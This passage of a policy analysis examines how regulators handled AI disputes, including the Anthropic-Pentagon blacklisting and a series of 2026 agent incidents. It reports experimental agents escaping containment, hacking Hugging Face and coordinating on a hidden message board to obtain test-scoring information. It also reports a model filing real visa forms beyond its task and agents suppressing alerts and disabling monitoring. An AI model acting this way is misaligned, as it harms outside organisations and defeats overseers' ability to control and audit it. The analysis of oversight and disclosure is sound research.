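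The agreements concern who decides about safety. They don't set a maximum failure rate for models or require outside testing of them. An official can check whether the committee exists and who sits on it, but will find it harder to tell whether its members asked the right questions.

Thirteen months later, California sued the Foundation and the company over the hacking incidents of summer 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relied on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights that a community shares. The suit therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke the 2025 terms, which may not have covered this danger. The models involved were undergoing internal tests, so a committee with power over releases could have done its job on every release without preventing the incidents.

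### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In the last of the five disputes, the government was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on a model, and the developer refused on safety grounds. The undisputed facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of two lawsuits.

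Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had worked together well. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The contract terms always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

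In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. From December he and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged emails and draft contract language while both sides argued their case in public.

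The department objected to any company holding a veto, and no commander would want to have to ask a supplier for approval in the middle of a battle. Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

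On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

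Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. The formal determination followed on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

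The email suggests that the two sides might still have been able to agree on terms after the department had imposed its harshest measure. The department could have taken the milder step of ending the contract and buying from someone else at any point, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its vendors, but found nothing in the record showing which less severe measures it had considered.

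### What the review of Anthropic consisted of

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated March 2, after the president and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during operations. According to the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Outside cloud companies and the department also tested each new version before approving it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Michael didn't explain in the memorandum why the tests would miss hidden faults.

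In court, the government dropped its claim about access to deployed models and argued mainly that it could no longer trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. The department already had tests that Anthropic did not control. Such tests ought to build trust, but these measured how well Claude worked. No test could settle the dispute, which was about who decided how the department could use Claude.

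On August 27 Judge Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation violated the statute the department had used, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She rejected a claim about the president's powers and claims against some agencies that had done nothing or taken only temporary steps.

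The government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Challenges to designations under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

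The second statute refers to a risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

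The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only once to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

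Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that developers would avoid safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could get them blacklisted, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported. The majority's reading gives a developer a reason to leave restrictions out of a model it sells to the government. However, the warning comes from a brief supporting Anthropic, and no one has yet shown that a developer removed a safeguard because of the ruling. Officials kept working with Anthropic on other projects during the lawsuit. In April, the White House held talks with the company about its new Mythos model, and Anthropic described them as constructive.

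### The five disputes side by side

| Dispute | Relations before | How it surfaced | Review | Strongest power used | Result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Mixed, with one recent informal fix | An injury, then another agency's information | By a law firm that Cruise and GM hired | Suspension of permits | Fines, consent order, deferred prosecution | Barely tested, because GM closed the service |
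| OpenAI in Italy | None | A data breach | By the regulator itself | Emergency ban | Changes to the service, later a fine | The changes got ChatGPT back, but a court annulled the fine |
| Rytr | No known dispute | An FTC investigation | By the regulator itself | Complaint | Consent order | About a year |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Months of talks | The company's own proposal | By the attorneys general | Power to contest the restructuring in court | Promises on governance | Apparently, though California sued over other conduct |
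| Anthropic | Good | A contract negotiation | A four-page memorandum | Exclusion from military contracts | One court ruling for each side | One designation remains in force |

Regulators got their strongest results when they could stop a developer from doing something it badly wanted to do. Italy kept ChatGPT offline, the DMV took Cruise's cars off the road, and two attorneys general could hold up a restructuring. Fines had much less effect. But authorities tend to suspend a service when they already see a serious danger, and developers may make concessions partly because of that danger. Anthropic responded to a comparable threat by suing, partly because it regarded the two restrictions as essential to its purpose.

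Authorities stopped both Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco and ChatGPT in Italy within weeks of an incident. ChatGPT was back in a month, but Cruise's driverless cars never returned to the city. Candor may be one reason. The DMV accused Cruise of hiding what had happened, whereas OpenAI's changes were easy to see, although the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report its breach properly. Cruise had also injured someone, and its owner was losing patience with the cost. Any of these differences could explain the outcome. Anthropic had been open about its two restrictions from the start, which helped it before Judge Lin but did not prevent the blacklisting.

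Rytr's order was set aside after a change of administration. Priorities can shift almost as sharply within a single administration, as in the Anthropic dispute, where the same defense department awarded the contract and imposed the ban within eight months. A developer with a good record can't rely on officials to value that record if their superiors want something else.

The list leaves out disputes that were settled quietly, which might be the best evidence for candor as a cause. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of candor, a power to suspend and a change of government. Each can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, so at least three have no example here.

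## The 2026 agent incidents: disclosure, outside review and government demands

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the live internet and interfered with organizations outside the tests. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Regulators in Europe and the United States began to question both companies, and none of these disputes had ended by December. The cases can still be compared because the two developers had similar failures within a few months and were not always the first to disclose them.

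### How each incident came to light

Between July 11 and 13, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The California Department of Justice emphasizes this sequence in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from the victim that it had lost control of its agents. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were already out.

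On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Some of those tests dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of the earliest problems about three months after they occurred. The timing suggests that Anthropic rechecked its old tests because of the OpenAI incident.

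In June, OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The sites apparently included the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reportedly knew about the portal in August and told the Australian government on September 10, a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks, depending on the day in August. The government could have used that time to check what else the agents had read.

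Anthropic itself reported two stranger episodes. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the company for taking about two months to tell them.

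| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | It already knew |
| Three organizations | April onward | Apparently Anthropic | Unclear, but public on July 30 |
| Australian government sites | June | OpenAI, by August | September 10 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | By October 9 |
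| Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October |

Most of the delay in the police case came before Anthropic knew of the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer learns of an incident, would have saved a few days at most. Economic models of settlement assume that a developer knows its own faults and decides whether to admit them. That assumption fits Merrow but not a company that has lost track of what its agents are doing.

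Victims also differ in how likely they are to notice. A hosting company watches its servers closely, while a police department that receives a false tip has no reason to suspect an AI model. If regulators had waited for complaints, they would probably have heard about Hugging Face but not about the visa forms.

### Three reports on one attack

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published reviews of the attack the same day. METR tests what advanced AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave.

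OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Such an admission is more believable than a denial because it hurts the company.

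OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. Both statements can be true if each company was counting only its own customers, but a regulator who read only OpenAI's report would have gotten a milder account of the incident.

METR's review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information on how their test was scored rather than the answers. Hugging Face, which could see only its own side of the break-in, had thought they wanted the answers. Securing the answers would fix the problem under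 Hugging Face's explanation, but under METR's, any computer that holds information about the test could become a target.

METR and Redwood could learn what happened inside OpenAI's systems only from records that OpenAI had kept and was willing to share. The three reports agree that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but reviewers working from the same records tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the records were complete.

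The reviews created a shared account of the attack. California's lawyers use the same figure of 700 agents in their complaint and don't claim that OpenAI misdescribed the break-in. They dispute whether OpenAI should have seen it coming and how many similar incidents it has had. A review of one attack can't establish how many similar incidents there were. Outside researchers independently found some, but fewer than OpenAI later admitted to the state.

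The reviewers also did not work for any authority that could close the case. Neither California nor the European Commission had chosen METR or Redwood, agreed to their questions, or promised to accept their findings. The theory predicts that a review helps settle a dispute when both sides accept the reviewer beforehand, which had not happened here. OpenAI gained some public credibility from the review but no agreement with officials.

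### The pledge to host evaluators

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers host outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

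An evaluator already on site could do some things that METR and Redwood could not do in August. If California is right that there were warning signs in the weeks before July 11, an evaluator with access to the agents' logs might have seen them. The evaluator could also have kept a running count of incidents, giving officials a figure that didn't come from the developer's lawyers.

However, the pledges have no more legal force than the White House accord, and their value depends on terms that a one-line promise leaves open, such as who pays the evaluator and who decides when the placement ends. In Gujarat, auditors misreported pollution much more often when the factories they audited chose and paid them. An embedded evaluator has an extra reason to be lenient, since it is harder to write a damning report about people one sees every day.

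The evaluator's duty to officials is harder to settle. Engineers will speak less freely if the evaluator must report its findings to the regulator, but the regulator will learn little if the evaluator is barred from sharing them. One workable compromise would be for the evaluator to report the number and dates of incidents to the regulator automatically, and everything else to the developer first. Neither company seems to have committed to anything so specific.

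### The AI Office's cooperative year, and after

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the office's supervision during that year as "very cooperative". His account carries more weight than the office's praise of itself would, but a lawyer who has to deal with the office for years has little reason to criticize it harshly.

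The first formal requests followed within weeks. Mätzler dates them to August 24, while other accounts give August 29. The earlier date is more likely because his firm's clients were the kind of company that received the requests. The later date may be when the news got out. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead, because developers can ignore simple requests about AI systems but not requests about models.

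Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that these covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. On security, the office asked whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report of October 14. Constantin (2026) relays that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* and notes that her own outlet had not verified it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also describe an approach about the incidents in October, and say that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU.

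Virkkunen gave a later date, telling reporters in Lisbon that the office had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, November 6, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. The accounts are consistent if there were three rounds: general questions in August, questions about the incidents in October, and a follow-up in November. But Virkkunen mentioned only two, and the October round may be the August letters, reported with the wrong date. The letters are confidential, so the sequence remains uncertain.

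Virkkunen said the AI Office sent its November questions because it lacked an overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press, although both companies had reported incidents to it, as the Act requires. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

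The developers reported case by case, as required, but officials still could not say how big the problem was. A request for information can fix that if the developer has a list of incidents, but a developer can honestly report everything it knows and still leave out incidents it never noticed. Officials who suspect this have to ask how the company looks for incidents and then check the method themselves.

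The office has escalated step by step, as responsive regulation recommends. It began with a year of cooperation and voluntary documents, then moved to compulsory questions, and, according to Bloomberg, planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Proceedings against two of the best-known American companies could worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Under the settlement model, that risk gives the Commission more reason to avoid a fight, so it should be willing to accept less in a deal than the fine alone would suggest.

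### Does the AI Act reach a model still in testing?

The agents ran on models that their developers were testing, so lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the incidents. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an agent attacking a stranger's servers on its own.

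A Commission official answered that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official and predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal fights. Bloomberg's sources had the narrower idea of treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

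The plain wording favors the lawyers. The exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and a model's escape doesn't put it there. The official relies on the exemption's purpose. Legislators could exempt laboratory tests because a contained test affects nobody, and that reason doesn't apply when a test isn't contained. Both companies have also signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, in which they commit to reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission could cite those commitments without winning the argument about testing, although a code that implements the Act can hardly apply more widely than the Act itself.

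The timing of the tests may matter more for Anthropic than for OpenAI. California describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as experimental versions. If any of the Claude models in Anthropic's three breaches was already on sale, the exemption would not cover its tests, because they took place after the model's release.

A disagreement about scope can block a settlement even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose the Commission puts the chance that judges will accept its reading at 80 percent, and a developer puts it at 30 percent. Both think the Commission would have a 75 percent chance of proving a fault if the Act applied. The Commission then puts its overall chance of winning at 60 percent, and the developer puts it at 22.5 percent. The gap of 37.5 points is nearly twice the largest gap at which Merrow's dispute could still settle. An audit of the agents would not narrow it, because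 the gap comes from different predictions of how judges will read Article 2. OpenAI's win on jurisdiction in Rome won't have made the company more pessimistic about such arguments.

### The White House demands reports

The White House responded within days to Anthropic's account of the visa applications. On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up that month, announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reports that the Force was reacting to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

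The Force stated no penalty for a developer that stays silent. Its announcement isn't a law, and a company that ignored it would not obviously have broken one, so an official who wanted to punish silence would need some other legal authority. The administration can also put pressure on developers in other ways, as it did in February with the order that removed Anthropic's products from federal agencies.

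The following week, the Force put Emil Michael in charge of designing the process developers use to report incidents. Michael wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's blacklisting, so the company would be reporting its failures through a process designed by an opponent in court. Nothing suggests that he would misuse the reports, but developers will consider who reads them when deciding how much to write down.

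The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Hoefer describes their definitions in some detail:

- A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
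- A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.
- An action that an outside attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, is not primarily a control incident.

These definitions cover much more than the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which applies only after harm has occurred. Anthropic's visa-form incident fits the first definition, although the State Department lost nothing. Merrow's weak-filter case would fit none of them, because people tricked its model and no agent acted on its own. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-proof logs, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

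Tamper-resistant logs are the most valuable item in the document because they would help with the failure Virkkunen described, in which a company doesn't know what its agents have done, but they are optional. Developers can't tell from the Force's mandate whether it covers near-misses.

### The Federal Trade Commission

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Curi's source. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun in the summer.

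The agency's request for marketing materials suggests it may build a case by comparing what a company told customers about its safeguards with what the internal documents show, much as it did with Air AI's sales claims. It also plans to make senior executives testify. Because it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, a consent order would be more useful to it than a win in court. Both sides have reasons to settle if the documents are bad for the developers.

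Curi's source also said that demands would later go to third-party AI organizations. The source didn't name them, but METR must be a candidate, since it has read the messages that the agents exchanged. Such demands make sense for the agency because a reviewer's notes are evidence that the developer can't edit, and they may contain findings left out of a short public report.

FTC demands for reviewers' records may make the next review harder. METR could study the attack because OpenAI agreed to share its records. A developer that expects the reviewer's notes to end up at the FTC has reason to share less, or to hire a law firm instead and claim legal privilege. The embedded evaluators would be in a worse position than METR because they would see much more, over a longer time. The FTC could limit the damage by asking reviewers only for their methods and for any finding that a developer had asked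 them to leave out. That would discourage developers from pressuring reviewers without making every conversation with them a risk.

The demands also complicate the Force's request for openness, because Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, co-chairs the Force. A developer that reports an incident to the Force is reporting it to the head of an agency that is already investigating the developer. American aviation avoids this problem by having pilots report to NASA instead of the regulator.

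### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office investigated OpenAI's restructuring for a year and a half and ended that dispute in October 2025 through "extensive negotiations" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). It moved faster in 2026. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16, 47 days after the subpoena.

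The state says OpenAI's poor cooperation is part of the reason. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively and that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

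OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure neither side disputes. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, at most a third of the total. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that these are company-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have used a different definition to count the 27. Even so, someone relying on its public disclosures in October would have greatly underestimated how often this happened.

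Much of the rest of the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His lawyers also point out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but the state argues that the company's history of warnings shows the attack was foreseeable. This argument should worry anyone who wants developers to publish research on dangers, because it is harder to accuse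 a company of knowing about a risk if it never warned of it.

The state makes two claims, neither of which depends on a law written for AI. It alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses and public institutions outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

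California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. A range this wide does not help the two sides agree on a settlement amount. The state also wants the court to take away any profits from the alleged violations and to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI probably wants to avoid the testing order most, but that is also the part the two sides could most easily negotiate, since OpenAI says it is already building more isolated environments.

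California sued even though the AI industry helps fund its budget. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general may have been willing to sue because he is elected in his own right and doesn't write the budget. The suit runs against the expectation that officials go easy on industries that fund their governments, but one case doesn't show that such capture is unlikely elsewhere.

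Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). By December, his office had not sued Anthropic, and no court had ruled on the case against OpenAI.

### The other states

Other states are suing OpenAI over a separate issue, the safety of ChatGPT for children and vulnerable users. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), eight attorneys general each filed a case in their own state's court on October 14. Florida had sued earlier, in what its attorney general's office calls the first such case by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Some sources count nine suits, probably because they include Florida's. California's suit over the agents brings the total to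 ten.

These cases affect the dispute over the agents because OpenAI must consider all of them when it negotiates any one. If it conceded in San Francisco that its safety statements were misleading, lawyers in nine other courts would quote the concession. It may prefer to offer California money and changes to its testing, without any admission.

Arizona may be going further. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, said on November 18 that her office had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). This claim rests on a single Vietnamese news site and needs confirmation. If it is true, careful lawyers would change their advice, because a company can budget for civil penalties, but engineers who fear prosecution may refuse to discuss an incident at all.

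### Whether coming forward helped

Economic theory predicts that a record of openness earns a developer milder demands. Five months of events give that idea little support.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First major incident | The victim found it | The company disclosed it |
| EU AI Office | Formal questions about incidents | The same |
| Federal Trade Commission | A demand of more than 50 pages | The same |
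| Super Intelligence Force | Subject to the reporting mandate | The same, after a public rebuke |
| California | Lawsuit | Under examination, no lawsuit |

The EU and the FTC have treated the two companies almost identically, although Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself and OpenAI learned of its breaches from the victim. The Force used its sharpest language against Anthropic, over forms that nobody processed and that the government might never have connected with an AI model. Officials may have been reacting to whose website it was. Anthropic was also in court against the same administration, and a company with friendlier relations might have received a phone call instead.

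Virkkunen has said that other developers had incidents too, and she named Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, to the EU's scientific advisers. Neither company has so far been reported as a recipient of the FTC's October demands or the EU's November questions. Their incidents may have been less serious, or the two companies that published the most may have given officials the most to ask about. The second explanation would fit the risk identified in Scholz's model, that firms that volunteer information get closer supervision.

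Only California has treated the companies differently, and it objects to OpenAI withholding information as much as to the attack. Punishing concealment gives developers a reason to be open, even if the regulator never rewards openness. But the size of the attack on Hugging Face would also explain a lawsuit, and so would the fact that California started with OpenAI.

Leniency usually comes at the end of a case, when an authority sets a fine or decides not to bring charges. The Garante, for example, credited OpenAI's cooperation only when it fined the company. In the American pollution records, facilities that disclosed violations received fewer inspections over several years. A developer that disclosed in July 2026 could still be better off in 2028 for having done so, but it cannot know that now.

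### Compulsion and candour

OpenAI's own count is the strongest argument for compelling disclosure. The company was publishing reports and inviting outsiders to review them, but it had disclosed at most a third of its incidents. A state with subpoena power got the full number within weeks. Under voluntary disclosure, the Commission, the FTC and the public had not learned how often incidents happened, the most important fact about the problem.

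Competition is another argument for mandatory disclosure. A developer that discloses alone looks more dangerous than rivals that keep quiet, and it loses customers and investors as a result. If the law makes everyone report, the honest company no longer stands out. This may be one reason for the renewed calls for tighter rules on November 30. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies made these calls and pointed to their own decisions to pause tests and hold back models, which cost them money that a less careful rival would save.

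The other side fears that officials will get more reports but learn less from them. Hoefer writes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need that information to avoid the same failure, and prosecutors or plaintiffs need it to prove negligence. California's complaint shows that the fear is reasonable, because it includes a paragraph for each unwelcome finding OpenAI published about its own monitoring.

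The problem is worse for small incidents. Officials might notice only one in fifty incidents like the visa applications on their own. A developer that cares only about money would then need a reduction in the penalty of more than 98 percent to come forward, and no American or European authority has promised AI developers anything close to that. Anthropic reported the applications anyway, so the money at stake in a single incident was not its only consideration. It may have wanted to set an example. It was also about to file for a public share offering, which it did in late October, and investors can sue a company that hides serious problems from them.

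Regulators could treat the facts of an incident separately from the developer's analysis of it. A developer would have to report every incident, with the date, the model involved and the organizations affected, and would face a heavy penalty for leaving one out. Its internal study of why the incident happened would go to a body without enforcement powers, and courts could not use it as evidence, although regulators could still investigate the events themselves. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI policy research group, that recommends extending reporting to near-misses and encouraging candid early reports. This arrangement would serve both aims. The drawback is that the European Commission needs proof of intent or negligence to fine a developer over a model, and that proof would often be in the internal study.

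A developer could also exploit such a rule by putting every damaging fact into the protected study. Aviation excludes crimes and accidents from its protection, and an AI regulator might do the same for incidents that harm outsiders. The Hugging Face attack would then be open to full investigation, while OpenAI's escapes that reached nobody would be protected. Officials would need a way to check whether an incident harmed outsiders, and the logs that the three agencies recommend would be the natural place to look.

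So far the threat of enforcement has not stopped the companies from disclosing problems. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip in October, after the FTC had confirmed its investigation and California had served its subpoena on OpenAI. OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing such incidents on September 16, according to Soha, and it kept publishing research on the weaknesses of its monitoring into November. But all of that came before November 16, when developers first saw how a state could use their reports in a complaint. Disclosures made in 2027 will be better evidence of how enforcement affects openness. If they come later, describe fewer causes and read as if a lawyer wrote them, the critics of compulsion will have been right that it makes companies less open.
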